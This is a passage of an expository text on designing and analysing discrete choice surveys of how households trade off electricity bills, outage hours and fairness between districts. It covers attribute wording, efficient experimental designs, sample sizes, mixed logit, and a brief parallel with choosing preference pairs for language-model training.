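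The price rose sharply when the networks repeated the exercise. In Forethought's *Customer Values Analysis* (2024), households in the Powercor network, which serves regional areas, valued reliability for the worst-served customers at $159.85 per kilowatt-hour, up from $25.40 in 2021.

Most of that jump probably comes from the calculation rather than a change in customers' preferences. Forethought took the total that customers would pay, gave each improvement a share according to its importance in the survey, and divided that share by the size of the improvement. The proposal for worst-served areas was to reduce the number of customers with more than 500 minutes of outages a year from 22,572 to 15,000. Dividing by such a small improvement probably explains much of the high price per kilowatt-hour. Forethought warns that its unit values depend on the size of the proposed improvements and don't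 show how customers rank them. In the report's worked examples for carbon emissions, the same survey answers give $11.50 a tonne when the improvement is 710,000 tonnes and $135.55 a tonne when it is about 60,000.

The planner can still get a rough estimate from the two Powercor figures. Suppose the worst-served tenth of districts gain one hour of supply. The average outage falls by 0.1 hours, so the fairness gap narrows by 0.9 hours. In her formula, an hour for everyone is worth $2 per household, so an hour for a tenth of households would be worth $0.20 at the ordinary value of reliability, if those households use as much electricity as everyone else. Powercor customers valued worst-served reliability at 1.19 times the AER's figure for Victoria in 2021 and 3.25 times in 2024. Multiplying $0.20 by each ratio and dividing by 0.9 gives $0.26 and $0.72 per hour of gap. Plan C overtakes Plan A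 only if an hour of gap is worth more than $0.80, so it loses on both estimates, but narrowly on the second.

In Powercor's *Trade off evaluations workshops*, people wanted more equitable service across the community but rejected the largest bill increases. In AusNet's survey, Lewers asked people what they would pay for better reliability in the worst-served places and, separately, for one fewer hour-long outage of their own. Direct questions like these can show how much people would pay for each improvement, but they don't make people choose between the two.

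None of these studies varied the bill, the average outage and the gap between districts in the same choice tasks, so there is no direct estimate of how much longer people would let their own outages last to shorten those in the worst-served districts.

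## Choosing and wording the attributes

The planner therefore has to write her own survey, and she can't yet show her three symbols to households. Three hours without power could mean one outage or six, and few people have thought about a "fairness gap". If respondents interpret an attribute differently than she intended, its coefficient will measure something else, and a better statistical model won't correct that.

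### From a long list to a short one

Researchers usually begin with far too many attributes. *Using a discrete choice experiments to explore societal preferences* (Vargas, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) examined what Australians value in publicly funded drugs for rare diseases. The researchers drew up 35 candidate attributes from published studies and two small focus groups, reduced them to six, and settled on five after a session with specialists in choice experiments. They then piloted the survey with 113 people to check that respondents understood it and that the models would work.

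For the network, the steps might be these:

1. The planner reads complaints, outage records and planning documents, and interviews engineers and households, including some in the worst-served districts.
2. She lists everything they say matters, such as the length of outages, storms, local jobs and who pays.
3. She removes whatever doesn't differ between plans and merges items that overlap.
4. A dozen or so people work through draft choice tasks while thinking aloud. She may find that some of them take "average household" to mean their own.
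5. She runs a pilot with about a hundred people and checks that the coefficients have the expected signs.

While cutting the list, she should describe outcomes where she can, rather than the means of achieving them. Mariel, Hoyos and colleagues (2021), in *Environmental Valuation with Discrete Choice Experiments*, warn that the means can have side effects, such as local jobs, that people value separately. If a choice task mentions that solar batteries will narrow the gap, some respondents will choose that option because they support solar power, not because it narrows the gap.

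### The bill

The payment vehicle is the way people would pay, such as a tax, a fee or a bill. Mariel and colleagues recommend one that is realistic, compulsory and suited to the good. An electricity bill is realistic and hard to avoid, but it may not suit every part of a plan. Someone who thinks taxes or company profits should pay for remote districts may reject every plan, and those rejections would look like indifference to outages.

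The planner also has to state who pays and for how long. If respondents read only that "the bill rises by $4", some will assume that poorer households are exempt and others that everyone pays the same. The bill coefficient will then include their feelings about how the cost is shared.

The top price should be high enough that people sometimes refuse it. In the study by Vargas and colleagues, the highest cost to the government was $200 million a year, but the coefficients imply that respondents would have the government spend roughly $250 million, more than any cost they were shown, on a drug that adds five years of life. With the planner's invented coefficients, cutting two hours off the average outage and four hours off the gap is worth $6 a month, so a typical respondent would refuse such a plan at the planner's top price of $10.

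### Hours without power

The same number of hours without power in a year can come from many short outages or a few long ones. The Australian regulator's figures imply that a household would pay about $2.50 a month to avoid a one-hour outage each year, and $14.50 to avoid a twelve-hour one. If every one-hour outage is equally bad, twelve of them are about twice as bad as a single twelve-hour outage. The planner can make frequency and duration separate attributes, or hold one of them fixed. The simplest wording for her *R* is "hours without power in a year, in outages of about an hour each", but then she can't use the result to value long outages.

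An average represents rare, large failures poorly. A storm that cuts off the region for three days once in fifty years adds only 72 / 50 = 1.44 hours a year to the average, which would look like slightly worse routine service. If plans differ in this risk, it needs its own attribute, and the planner has to exclude the storm hours from *R*.

She also has to choose how to show the probability. A 2 percent chance each year is the same risk as an 18 percent chance over ten years or a 45 percent chance over thirty, but it sounds much smaller. Using one period and one denominator for all plans, such as "20 in 1,000 each year", at least keeps the format from making one plan look safer than another. A grid of 1,000 squares with 20 shaded may help people who find such numbers hard to picture.

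### Four meanings of fairness

Manski complains that public debate uses "equity" and "fairness" vaguely, and notes that different kinds of equity often can't be achieved together. If a treatment works better for some groups of patients than others, giving it to all groups at the same rate produces unequal health. Likewise, if remote lines cost more to repair, equal spending per district produces unequal outages.

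Whether Plan B seems fair depends heavily on how fairness is defined. Suppose the average household now loses power for five hours a year, while households in the worst-served tenth of districts lose it for 13. The poorest fifth of households pay 12 percent of network charges because they use less electricity. Plan B would add a flat $6 a month to every bill. The company held a hearing in every district before proposing it.

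| Form of fairness | Today | Plan B | Verdict on Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the worst-served tenth and the average | 8 hours | 8 hours | No change |
| Level in the worst-served tenth | 13 hours | 10 hours | Fairer |
| Share of cost borne by the poorest fifth | 12% of network charges | 20% of the new charge | Less fair |
| Fair procedure | No plan to judge | Hearing in every district | Fair, whatever the hours |

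Even the gap between the worst-served districts and the average is ambiguous. The difference stays at eight hours, but the ratio nearly doubles, from 2.6 to five. In *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of local electricity networks, many of them about how much solar power each home may feed into the grid. Equal shares was the most common idea of fairness in these studies, but the reviewers found no systematic rationale behind the choice of measures.

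The main argument against using the gap is that a plan can narrow it by making service worse for everyone except the worst-served. Using the level of service in the worst-served tenth avoids this problem and fits the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off, but this measure overlaps with ordinary reliability.

How costs are shared matters for public support. *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (2025) cites research arguing that people may turn against climate policies if the costs of clean energy fall hardest on the poor. But a network company can often change who pays without changing what it builds, so the planner may do better to settle the question of who pays separately from what to build.

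A fair procedure is hard to trade against hours because it can treat people equally beforehand and very unequally afterwards. Manski's discussion of lotteries gives the example of a random draw for military service, and a draw to decide which district gets the next upgrade would have the same effect. If the planner can guarantee hearings under every plan, she doesn't need an attribute for them.

### Counting the same hours twice

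The worst-served districts are part of the average, so an hour saved there can enter the score twice. Let *W* be the hours lost in the worst-served tenth, which makes the gap *G* equal to *W* − *R*. The planner's formula can then take either of two forms:

V = −0.10C − 0.20R − 0.05G

V = −0.10C − 0.15R − 0.05W

The preferences are identical in both versions, but the coefficient on *R* is smaller in the version with *W*. There it measures the value of lowering the average while outages in the worst-served districts stay the same. In the version with the gap, it measures the value of cutting everyone's outages by an hour, including those in the worst-served districts.

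Combining numbers from the two versions can give the wrong total. If every household gains an hour, the gap stays the same, and the improvement is worth $2 in the version with the gap. The version with *W* gives the same total, $1.50 + $0.50. A planner who takes $2 for reliability from one survey and adds $0.50 for the worst-served level from the other gets $2.50, which is 25 percent too much. This could easily happen if she combined the regulator's value for reliability with a value from a separate survey about poorly served areas.

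### What happens when a survey uses the word "fair"

A planner could avoid these definitions by labeling each plan "fair" or "unfair". Kosmidis (2019), in *Distributional Fairness in Road Safety Policies*, did something similar, but only after much preparation. He held a focus group with six students and interviewed four older people, stopping when the last two interviews added nothing new. From these he identified seven aspects of a fair policy, such as which regions benefit, which road users lose time and which income groups pay.

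Seven aspects of fairness plus cost, lives saved and travel time would have made ten attributes, so he split the survey in two. Respondents first rated twelve policies, described by the seven aspects, from 1 (unfair) to 5 (fair). They then chose between pairs of policies described by four attributes:

- cost to the government (1, 5 or 10 million euros);
- deaths prevented each year (5, 10 or 15);
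- added travel time (5, 10 or 15 minutes a day);
- a fairness rating (1, 3 or 5).

The ratings show what people mean by fairness. Respondents thought it fairest for everyone to pay the same percentage of income, and least fair for everyone to pay the same amount. A flat $6 charge might therefore put some people off Plan B regardless of its effect on outages.

The choices are harder to interpret. A respondent who sees a rating of 5 beside a rating of 1 can tell which one deserves approval, but not who gains or loses. Mariel and colleagues caution that asking attitude questions before the choices can affect the choices, and this survey asked for twelve fairness ratings first. Kosmidis warns that his survey may have overstated the importance of fairness, because respondents knew the topic from the start and those who cared most about it may have been more likely to finish.

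He nevertheless concludes that people wouldn't give up a single life saved for a fairer policy. This conclusion seems to rest on a calculation error. His model codes the current number of road deaths as 1, 2 or 3, but he entered the actual Dutch figure of 678. With the correct code for about 700 deaths, one point of fairness is worth 0.404 / (0.346 + 0.098 × 2), or about 0.75 lives a year. Going from "unfair" to "fair" is worth about three lives. The model covers only 52 people, so this estimate is very rough, but it contradicts his conclusion.

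The planner can avoid much of this by showing the hours instead of the word. *Fairness trade-offs in hiring* (Burda and van Otterloo, 2026) took a similar approach, turning technical definitions of fairness into 12 statements that people could agree or disagree with. Questions about equality in general can come after the choice tasks.

### Asking customers or citizens

A customer question is about "your bill" and your own supply. In *Willingness to Pay for an Electricity Connection* (2024), Nigerian respondents imagined moving into a building without electricity and chose a service for it. A citizen question is about what should happen for everyone. Vargas and colleagues asked people to act as government advisers, and Kosmidis described national policies paid for through taxes.

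Customer answers measure what a household would give up for its own service. People know their own budgets, and the results are easy to compare with the regulator's values. But a customer has little reason to consider other districts, so this framing would tend to miss the fairness gap. Citizen answers can include what people want for others. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) covers the value people place on things they don't use themselves as well as on things they do. The citizen framing is also closer to the planner's decision, since she is choosing for the whole network.

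The weakness of using public spending as the cost attribute is that some respondents prefer more of it. Vargas and colleagues found that 21 percent of respondents preferred drugs that cost the government more. In one of Kosmidis's models, each extra million euros raised a policy's utility by 0.24 for the lowest income group and lowered it by 0.41 for the highest. Respondents may have taken high spending as a sign of a serious policy, or may not have thought of it as their own money. Kosmidis's estimates of willingness to pay for one point of fairness range from minus 37 million to plus 251 million euros because cost coefficients were near zero or had the wrong sign.

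For the network, a mixed wording such as "every household's bill, including yours, rises by $4 a month" seems best. Respondents then decide for everyone but also pay the increase themselves. The bill coefficient will combine concern for their own budget with concern for other people's. The planner can check how much this matters by giving a random half of the sample a version that mentions only "your bill".

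### The option of doing nothing

If respondents can choose only among Plans A, B and C, the planner learns which they like best but not whether they want any of them. Today's network, with no bill rise, five hours of outage and a gap of eight, has a utility of −1.40. Compared with doing nothing, Plan A is therefore worth $1 a month more, Plan B is worth the same, and Plan C is worth $0.50 less.

One problem with including the status quo is the effect described in *Choosing not to choose* (2018), in which people prefer no change by more than the attributes can explain. In the Australian regulator's survey, a similar effect was worth $7.70 a month. Some of these people may like things as they are, while others are objecting to the question. Mariel and colleagues suggest asking anyone who always picks the status quo why they did, to separate genuine refusals ("I cannot afford to pay") from protests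 ("someone else should pay").

Vargas and colleagues left out a "neither" option because a government has to decide on a drug even if neither choice appeals. Kosmidis used a useful compromise in which respondents first chose between two policies and then said whether they would vote for their choice in a referendum. He could therefore still learn about trade-offs from people who rejected both. He avoided asking respondents whether they would recommend the policy, in case they felt obliged to defend the choice they had just made.

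The planner should also describe what would happen if nothing were done. If old equipment will fail more often, the status quo option should describe the worse service people can expect in a few years rather than the service they have now.

### How many attributes people can handle

There is no fixed limit on the number of attributes. *Keep it green, simple and socially fair* (2021) used six to study electricity trading among Dutch households, while the Nigerian team kept its list short to reduce the burden on respondents. In Kosmidis's survey, 130 people answered the first rating task, which had seven attributes, and 87 answered the last. Another 16 left before the first choice task. Of the 71 who began the choice tasks, which had four attributes, four dropped out before the last one. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the least patient people had already left, but Kosmidis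 also suspects that the rating tasks contained too much information.

His pilot suggests that layout matters too. Three people who saw the policies as paragraphs had to reread them and preferred a table, and the three who saw a table had no wish to switch. A draft task for the network could look like this, with Plans A and C under neutral names:

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | No new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
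| Added to every household's monthly bill, including yours, for ten years | $4 | $8 | $0 |
| Hours without power in a year, average household | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Hours without power in a year, worst-served tenth of districts | 9 (6 more than average) | 4 (1 more than average) | 13 (8 more than average) |

The last row gives both the level and the gap, so nobody has to subtract, but the planner should enter only one of them in her formula. A fourth row for rare blackouts is worth adding only if the plans differ in that risk.

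## Choosing which comparisons to show

The draft task shows two plans beside today's network, and the planner must choose which two. Suppose the bill increase has six levels ($0 to $10 in steps of $2), and the average outage and the fairness gap have five each. That makes 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 possible plans and 150 × 149 / 2 = 11,175 possible pairs. She can show each person perhaps eight pairs. She would learn far more about people's trade-offs from some pairs than from others, so the selection, known as the experimental design, affects how many respondents she needs.

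### From every pair to a few dozen

The complete list of combinations is the full factorial design. The simplest way to shorten it is to draw tasks at random.

An orthogonal design selects the tasks more carefully, so that the attributes are uncorrelated across them. High bills appear with long outages as often as with short ones. If expensive plans always had short outages, the planner would struggle to tell a strong dislike of bills from a weak dislike of outages. Researchers usually also make each level appear equally often. Orthogonality gives the smallest standard errors in linear regression, but not necessarily in a logit model, where how informative an answer is also depends on how close the choice was.

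Neither method requires any knowledge of people's preferences, so both waste questions. In 4,575 of the 11,175 pairs, or 41 percent, one plan dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on all three attributes and better on at least one. Anyone who dislikes bills, outages and gaps will pick the dominant plan, whatever they would pay for an hour of supply.

### How much an answer reveals

For a task with two options, let d be the list of differences between their attributes and p the predicted probability that a person picks the first. The information in a set of tasks is then

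I = Σ p(1 − p) d d′

where d d′ is the table of every difference multiplied by every other, and the sum runs over the tasks. Statisticians call I the information matrix.

The weight p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when the odds are even and falls toward zero as the answer becomes predictable. The table d d′ grows with the square of the differences. Larger differences also tend to make a choice more predictable, which lowers the weight, so perfectly balanced tasks are not the best ones. *Design efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling* (Scarpa and Rose, 2008) cites a result by Kanninen that two-option designs work best when people split roughly 70 to 30.

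Inverting I gives the variances and covariances of the estimated coefficients for one respondent who answers every task. With N respondents, the planner divides them by N. The D-error compresses this matrix into one number:

D-error = [det(I⁻¹)]^(1/K)

Here det is the determinant, which measures the volume of uncertainty, and K is the number of coefficients. A D-efficient design is the design with the lowest D-error that a computer search finds. The search typically starts from a random selection, swaps tasks or levels, and keeps the swaps that lower the D-error.

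Because p depends on the coefficients, which the survey is meant to estimate, the researcher has to supply a prior. She can set every coefficient to zero, as if people chose at random, or enter her best guess. A Bayesian efficient design uses a distribution of guesses and minimizes the average D-error across them.

### Why a lower D-error may not help

In a simple example, plans differ only in the monthly bill and the yearly hours of outages, with coefficients of −0.10 and −0.20. Each task is written as the first plan's values minus the second's. In the task (4, −2), the first plan costs $4 more a month and has two fewer hours of outages a year. The example design consists of this task and (2, −4).

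1. For (4, −2), the difference in utility is −0.40 + 0.40 = 0, so p = 0.5 and the weight is 0.25.
2. For (2, −4), the difference is −0.20 + 0.80 = 0.60, so p = 0.646 and the weight is 0.229.
3. Adding the two weighted tables gives an information matrix with rows (4.92, −3.83) and (−3.83, 4.66). Its determinant is 8.24.
4. The D-error is 1 / √8.24 = 0.348.

Replacing (2, −4) with (−2, −4) adds a question with an obvious answer, because the first plan is now both cheaper and more reliable. Even so, the determinant rises to 19.66 and the D-error falls to 0.226, which is a 35 percent improvement in the design by the usual measure.

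But the planner wants the value of an hour, w = β_R / β_C. The delta method, which treats the ratio as a straight line close to the estimates, gives its variance:

Var(w) ≈ [Var(β_R) − 2w Cov(β_C, β_R) + w² Var(β_C)] / β_C²

| Task shown with (4, −2) | D-error | Var(β_C) | Var(β_R) | Covariance | Var(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −4) | 0.348 | 0.566 | 0.597 | 0.465 | 100 |
| (−2, −4) | 0.226 | 0.211 | 0.243 | 0.022 | 100 |

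The variance of willingness to pay is 100 per respondent in both designs, so with 400 people the standard error is √(100 / 400) = $0.50.

This happens because only (4, −2) tests the price of interest, $4 for two hours. The other task mostly helps to measure scale. A dominated pair is good for that, since how often people pick the worse plan shows how erratically they choose. But scale cancels out of the ratio, so a lower D-error need not mean a better estimate of the trade-off. Doubling both amounts in the (4, −2) task would help more. Offering four hours for $8 keeps the odds even and cuts the variance to 25, which halves the standard error to $0.25.

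A C-efficient design directly minimizes the variance of the willingness-to-pay estimate, or the sum of the variances when there are several attributes. Scarpa and Rose compared 15 designs of 20 tasks, each offering two options and the status quo. Their D-efficient design had a D-error of 0.120 and a total willingness-to-pay variance of 0.519, while their C-efficient design had a D-error of 0.153 and a total variance of 0.455. (Their summary table gives 2.030 instead of 0.519, but that total includes the constant for the status quo, as their separate results for each attribute show.) Choosing by D-error therefore raised the total variance by only 14 percent. The two criteria often agree reasonably well, and the planner's example is an extreme case.

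The D-error and the variance of willingness to pay can move in opposite directions when the assumed scale changes. When Scarpa and Rose halved every prior coefficient and searched for a design again, the D-error fell to 0.076 while the variance of willingness to pay roughly quadrupled, to 2.034. D-errors are comparable only if they are computed from the same prior.

### When the prior is wrong

Walker, Wang and colleagues (2018) give the strongest warning about efficient designs in *D-efficient or deficient?* They simulated travelers choosing between two ways of getting to a destination, which differed in time (30 to 72 minutes) and cost ($1 to $22). The aim was to estimate the value of time in dollars an hour. They built ten designs with 200 tasks each. Most of the designs that needed a prior estimate of the value of time used $20 an hour. They tested the eight one-stage designs on populations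 whose true value of time ranged from $0 to $100 an hour.

| Design | Prior value of time | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Steady up to about $80 |
| Orthogonal | None | Much like random |
| Orthogonal without dominated tasks | None, only the signs | Close to the efficient designs near $20, most robust above $50 |
| D-efficient, coefficients of zero | None | Much like random, better at $90 and $100 |
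| D-efficient | $20 | Best from $10 to $30, worst under $5 and above $40 |
| D-efficient, deliberately poor prior | $0 | Poor over most of the range |
| Bayesian, standard deviation $6 | Around $20 | Deteriorates from about $50 |
| Bayesian, standard deviation $12 | Around $20 | Deteriorates from about $80 |
| Two-stage, D-efficient | From a first sample | No more robust overall than one stage with zero priors |
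| Two-stage, Bayesian | From a first sample | Better than the D-efficient two-stage design, but no more robust overall than one stage |

The D-efficient design fails when travelers' values are far from its prior, because its tasks cluster around a price of $20 an hour. Travelers who value an hour at $70 or $90 pick the faster option in nearly every task, so researchers can't tell from the answers which of the two values a traveler holds. Walker and colleagues conclude that researchers should use efficient designs only when they have excellent priors. They argue that a random design, the easiest to make, performs about as well as any, and that removing the dominated tasks improves it.

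Their simulated travelers are very consistent, however, so a wrong prior is especially damaging. The cost coefficient is −1 per dollar. If a task misses the traveler's true trade-off by $5, the weight p(1 − p) drops from 0.25 to 0.007, and the answer provides almost no information. The planner's respondents are less consistent, with a bill coefficient of −0.10. The same $5 miss lowers the weight only to 0.235, a loss of 6 percent, so badly aimed questions are still somewhat informative.

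Walker and colleagues also tested a real design that the research team had built to study when Danish commuters leave for work. They simulated 16,200 choices and let the true coefficients differ from the priors by up to a factor of ten. Some standard errors rose by about 200 percent. The random design did about as well as the efficient one when the coefficients for arriving early or late were wrong, and mostly better when the cost or travel-time coefficient was much larger than expected. But these results were less clear-cut than in the simple case, and few researchers have priors wrong by a factor of ten.

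With an accurate prior, the gains from an efficient design can be large. In the comparison by Scarpa and Rose, the random designs had about eight times the D-error of the D-efficient one, and an ordinary orthogonal design had more than fifteen times. Even the best orthogonal design they found had almost three times the D-error, so it would need almost three times as many respondents for the same overall precision. All these figures depend on having an exactly correct prior, which researchers never have.

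Field evidence is more persuasive on this point, because real respondents' preferences may not match the prior used to build the design. Walker and colleagues describe an airline survey in which Bliemer and Rose ran pilots and then compared an orthogonal design of 108 tasks with two Bayesian efficient designs, one with only 18 tasks. Both efficient designs produced smaller standard errors but also different coefficients, so the choice of tasks may have affected the answers as well as their precision.

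For the planner, a Bayesian design with a wide prior is a sensible compromise. Estimates from earlier studies range from $0.40 to about $2.20 per hour of gap, too wide a range for a single guess. The free design program described in *New software tools for creating stated choice experimental designs* (van Cranenburgh and Collins, 2019) draws each coefficient from a triangular distribution between zero and twice the prior. A prior of $1.10 per hour of gap would therefore cover values from $0 to $2.20 and rule out those with the wrong sign.

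### What a pilot can add

Van Cranenburgh and Collins report that researchers most often get their priors from a pilot, and recommend Bayesian priors to allow for the remaining uncertainty. Walker and colleagues tested the pilot approach with a total of 1,000 responses, using either 50 or 200 in a first stage and designing the second stage from the resulting estimates. For moderate values of time, they got more precise results by using all 1,000 responses on a single design with zero priors, particularly after removing dominated tasks. The two-stage designs did better at extreme values.

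Each case was run only ten times, and the result may depend on how consistently people choose. Still, Bayesian second stages, which carried the pilot's standard errors forward, gave lower and less variable errors than second stages built on the point estimates alone, which shows the danger of treating estimates from 50 noisy responses as exact. The planner needs a pilot anyway to check her wording, so learning about the coefficients takes little extra work. She should use both the estimates and their standard errors in the final design.

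A more ambitious alternative is to update the design throughout the survey. Walker and colleagues describe a simulation by Bliemer and Rose in which this worked as well as knowing the true coefficients from the start, but updating the design makes data collection cumbersome.

### Removing obvious choices without removing too much

Van Cranenburgh and Collins built their program to discard dominated tasks automatically. Walker and colleagues generated 400 orthogonal tasks and kept 200 in which neither option was both cheaper and faster. Other researchers have warned that dominated tasks can bias the estimates. Walker and colleagues found no bias from including or excluding them, except that they had to keep tasks in which the options tied on one attribute and differed on the other. The planner should likewise keep some pairs with equal bills or equal outages.

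Scarpa and Rose tried a stricter rule, under which one option was always cheaper and worse on every other attribute. This forces a trade-off between cost and everything else, but the D-error was more than twenty times that of the D-efficient design. They attribute this to the limits the rule places on choice probabilities. For the planner, the rule would also tie short outages to narrow gaps, making it hard to learn whether people were paying for shorter outages or narrower gaps. Plan B would break the rule, but it is useful to show because it combines a short average outage with a wide gap.

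The options in efficient tasks tend to be close in utility, and van Cranenburgh and Collins note that respondents find these tasks harder. A tired respondent may choose less consistently or start ignoring an attribute, and the D-error doesn't account for either effect.

### How many people, and who sees which task

A common rule for sample size starts from statistical significance. If s is the standard error of a coefficient β for one respondent, the number of respondents needed is

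n = (1.96 × s / β)²

In the two-task example, the planner would need about 218 people to show that the bill matters, but only about 81 if she used the dominated pair. The smaller survey would give her a less precise value for an hour of supply, because that precision depends on the number of people and not on the dominated pair.

Van Cranenburgh and Collins give a design for which the formula requires two respondents. They point out that a survey meant to represent a population needs far more. The formula also assumes that the prior is right and that everyone has the same coefficients, so its result is a minimum.

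The planner can start from her decision instead. Plan C overtakes Plan A if an hour of gap is worth more than $0.80, and in her invented formula it is worth $0.50. Suppose one task offers eight hours off the gap for $4, with equal outages. If the estimate of the gap's value depends on this task, the variance is 6.25 per respondent. With about 267 respondents, an estimate of $0.50 would differ significantly from $0.80. She needs about 545 to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result, because sampling error could move the estimate closer to $0.80.

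She can spread a larger design over several groups of respondents, which researchers call blocking. Three blocks of eight tasks would let her use 24 tasks without asking anyone more than eight questions. She should assign respondents to blocks at random, and each block should cover most of the range of every attribute. If only one block contains the eight-hours-for-$4 task and that block needs about 545 people, she needs about 1,635 in all. Spreading several informative gap tasks across the blocks would reduce the total.

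### Designing for a model that may be wrong

The planner's formula so far treats each attribute separately, so it can't capture that an extra hour of average outage may bother people more when the worst-served districts are already far behind. To capture this, she would add an interaction term, *R* multiplied by *G*, with its own coefficient. A design made for separate effects may estimate that coefficient badly, but designing for every possible interaction wastes effort on those that turn out not to matter.

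Mao and Kessels (2026), in *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies*, propose a compromise between designing for a model with main effects only and designing for one with interactions. They score a design under each model, divide each score by that model's number of coefficients, and maximize the sum. They tested this method on an earlier survey about which healthcare treatments the public would prioritize. That survey had seven attributes and 42 tasks in three blocks of 14. Its researchers had planned for 12 interaction coefficients, but only the interactions of treatment type with disease severity and with patient age were significant.

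| Design | Efficiency relative to the ideal design | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects only | 75.89% | 0.0714 |
| Original survey | 78.64% | 0.0528 |
| Model-robust | 89.70% | 0.0370 |
| Ideal, with the true model known | 100% | 0.0361 |

The estimation error is the average squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients in 500 simulated surveys of 300 people. At 75.89 percent efficiency, the main-effects design needs about 32 percent more respondents than the ideal design, and the robust design needs about 11 percent more. The original survey scored low partly because it used an older search algorithm. Mao and Kessels used the same new algorithm for the other three designs, so those three can be compared fairly.

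The robust design, which guards against interactions, loses little efficiency when there are none. In a separate set of simulations, it was 97.88 percent as efficient as the main-effects design in that case. The planner has only three attributes and a handful of plausible interactions, so she has little reason to avoid it.

Mao and Kessels also held some attributes equal within each task, a format called a partial profile. This makes the tasks easier, and they cite a study in which dropout fell by 30 percent. It also helps to estimate interactions. If the two plans in a task have the same gap, and that gap is wide in some tasks and narrow in others, researchers can see whether the gap changes the value of an hour.

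The model can be wrong in a more basic way if people don't weigh attributes as the utility formula assumes. Some may instead compare the plans on each attribute and choose the one they would regret least. Van Cranenburgh and Collins show that designs optimized for one of these decision rules can be inefficient for the other, and their program can search for a design that works acceptably for both.

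### The same problem in training AI

Developers of language models face a similar choice about which responses to have people compare, because responses are cheap to generate but paying people to compare them is expensive. Reward models use the same logit, so the same mathematics applies.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model. They propose generating many responses to each prompt and paying for labels on only the most informative pairs. Their criterion is the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of F × Σ⁻¹, where Σ corresponds to the planner's information matrix and F measures how much an error in each parameter would harm the final model. Like C-efficiency, this criterion weights errors by their effect on the eventual goal.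 Han and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the trace determines both how well the method can do and how well any method could do, up to constant factors.

These designs also need a prior, and they use the language model as it was before preference training. This is reasonable because the training penalizes large departures from that model. In simulations, designs based on this prior did almost as well as designs based on the true parameters. Comparing mainly the responses that the model was most likely to produce worked poorly, even with more labels.

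In an experiment on film reviews, Han and colleagues selected 175 comparisons from 1,000 prompts. Models trained on the selected pairs wrote more positive reviews than models trained on the first 175 pairs when both had moved equally far from the original model. In a larger experiment, the researchers used half or 60 percent of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, chose responses from models trained on selected pairs more often than responses from models trained on arbitrary pairs. Arbitrary pairs are a weak baseline, and no people judged the final responses.

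Zhao and Jun (2026) raise a different objection in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They argue that D-optimality and related criteria aim to reduce uncertainty everywhere, although a reward model often only has to get the direction of each preference right. If the plausible range for a difference in score is 2 to 6, the estimate is imprecise but the winner is clear, whereas a much narrower range of −0.2 to 0.3 leaves the winner unknown. Their simpler algorithm therefore picks the pair whose range would have to shrink most before it excluded zero, collects an answer, and recalculates.

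Zhao and Jun show how much this can reduce the number of labels with an example in which every pair has a clear winner except one near-tie. With 100 pairs and a difference of 0.1 in the near-tie, a method based only on precision needs on the order of 10,000 labels, and theirs needs about 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also report better results than existing methods on real preference data. However, a survey that adapts to each answer is harder to analyze. To guarantee the accuracy of their more elaborate algorithm, they have to collect a fresh set of answers at the end, because the usual error bounds assume that earlier answers didn't influence the questions.

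Their goal suits a planner who only wants to rank plans, but under it, all wrong rankings are equally bad. Suppose an hour of gap is really worth $0.79, just below the $0.80 that would put Plan C ahead. Establishing that Plan A is better would take around 600,000 answers to a question comparing the two, while choosing Plan C by mistake would cost each household the equivalent of five cents a month. Han and colleagues' criterion avoids this waste by weighting errors by their consequences.

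## Estimating a spread of preferences with mixed logit

Fitting the planner's formula as a single logit would give everyone the same three coefficients, although earlier studies found that people disagree widely about fairness. A mixed logit uses the same formula but lets the coefficients vary from person to person, following a continuous distribution.

### What a single logit misses

Suppose a third of people always pick the cheapest plan, a third the one with the shortest average outage, and a third the one with the narrowest gap. Plans A, B and C then each get a third of the choices. The company now adds a Plan D, which costs $9, has a three-hour outage and closes the gap completely. Everyone who picked Plan C switches to Plan D, and nobody else does. A single logit can't predict this. If Plan D's predicted share is a third, the other plans must lose choices in proportion to their shares,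 so A, B and C each fall to 22 percent.

*Mixed Logit* (Train, 2010) lists three limits of the plain logit that the mixed logit removes. The plain logit imposes a fixed pattern of substitution between options, doesn't allow for random differences in taste, and treats the unobserved influences on a person's successive choices as unrelated.

Suppose four in five people give the gap no weight and one in five have a coefficient of −0.25, so they would pay $2.50 for each hour off the gap. The average coefficient is still −0.05, and the shares for Plans A, B and C are 35, 33 and 32 percent, almost the same as the single logit's 36, 33 and 31. But if a survey gave each person eight tasks like the choice between A and C, 1.2 percent would pick C every time, while the single logit predicts 0.2 percent. The planner can find the minority only by looking at each person's answers together.

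### An average of many logits

The mixed logit probability of choosing plan i is

P(i) = ∫ L(i | β) f(β | θ) dβ

Here β is one person's set of coefficients, and L is the ordinary logit probability for someone who has them. The function f describes how the coefficients are distributed across people, and θ contains the numbers that define it, usually a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient. Woerman, in *Week 11*, a set of lecture slides, describes the result as a weighted average of logit probabilities. For a person who answers T tasks, the same coefficients apply to every answer, so the product goes inside the integral:

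P(i₁, …, i_T) = ∫ L(i₁ | β) × … × L(i_T | β) f(β | θ) dβ

This integral has no simple formula, so researchers approximate it by simulation:

1. Choose starting values for the means and standard deviations, often with the plain logit's estimates as the means.
2. For one respondent, draw a set of coefficients from that distribution.
3. Compute the probability of each choice the respondent made, and multiply these together.
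4. Repeat this for a thousand or more draws, and average the products.
5. Do the same for every respondent, and add up the logarithms of the averages.
6. Adjust the means and standard deviations, reusing the same underlying random numbers, until the total stops rising.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. Suppose a respondent picks Plan C over A and then C over B, and there are only two draws of the gap coefficient, −0.25 and 0. The first draw gives the pair of choices a probability of 0.556 and the second gives 0.161, for an average of 0.359. Averaging each choice's probability across the draws and then multiplying gives 0.329, because this treats the two answers as if they came from different people.

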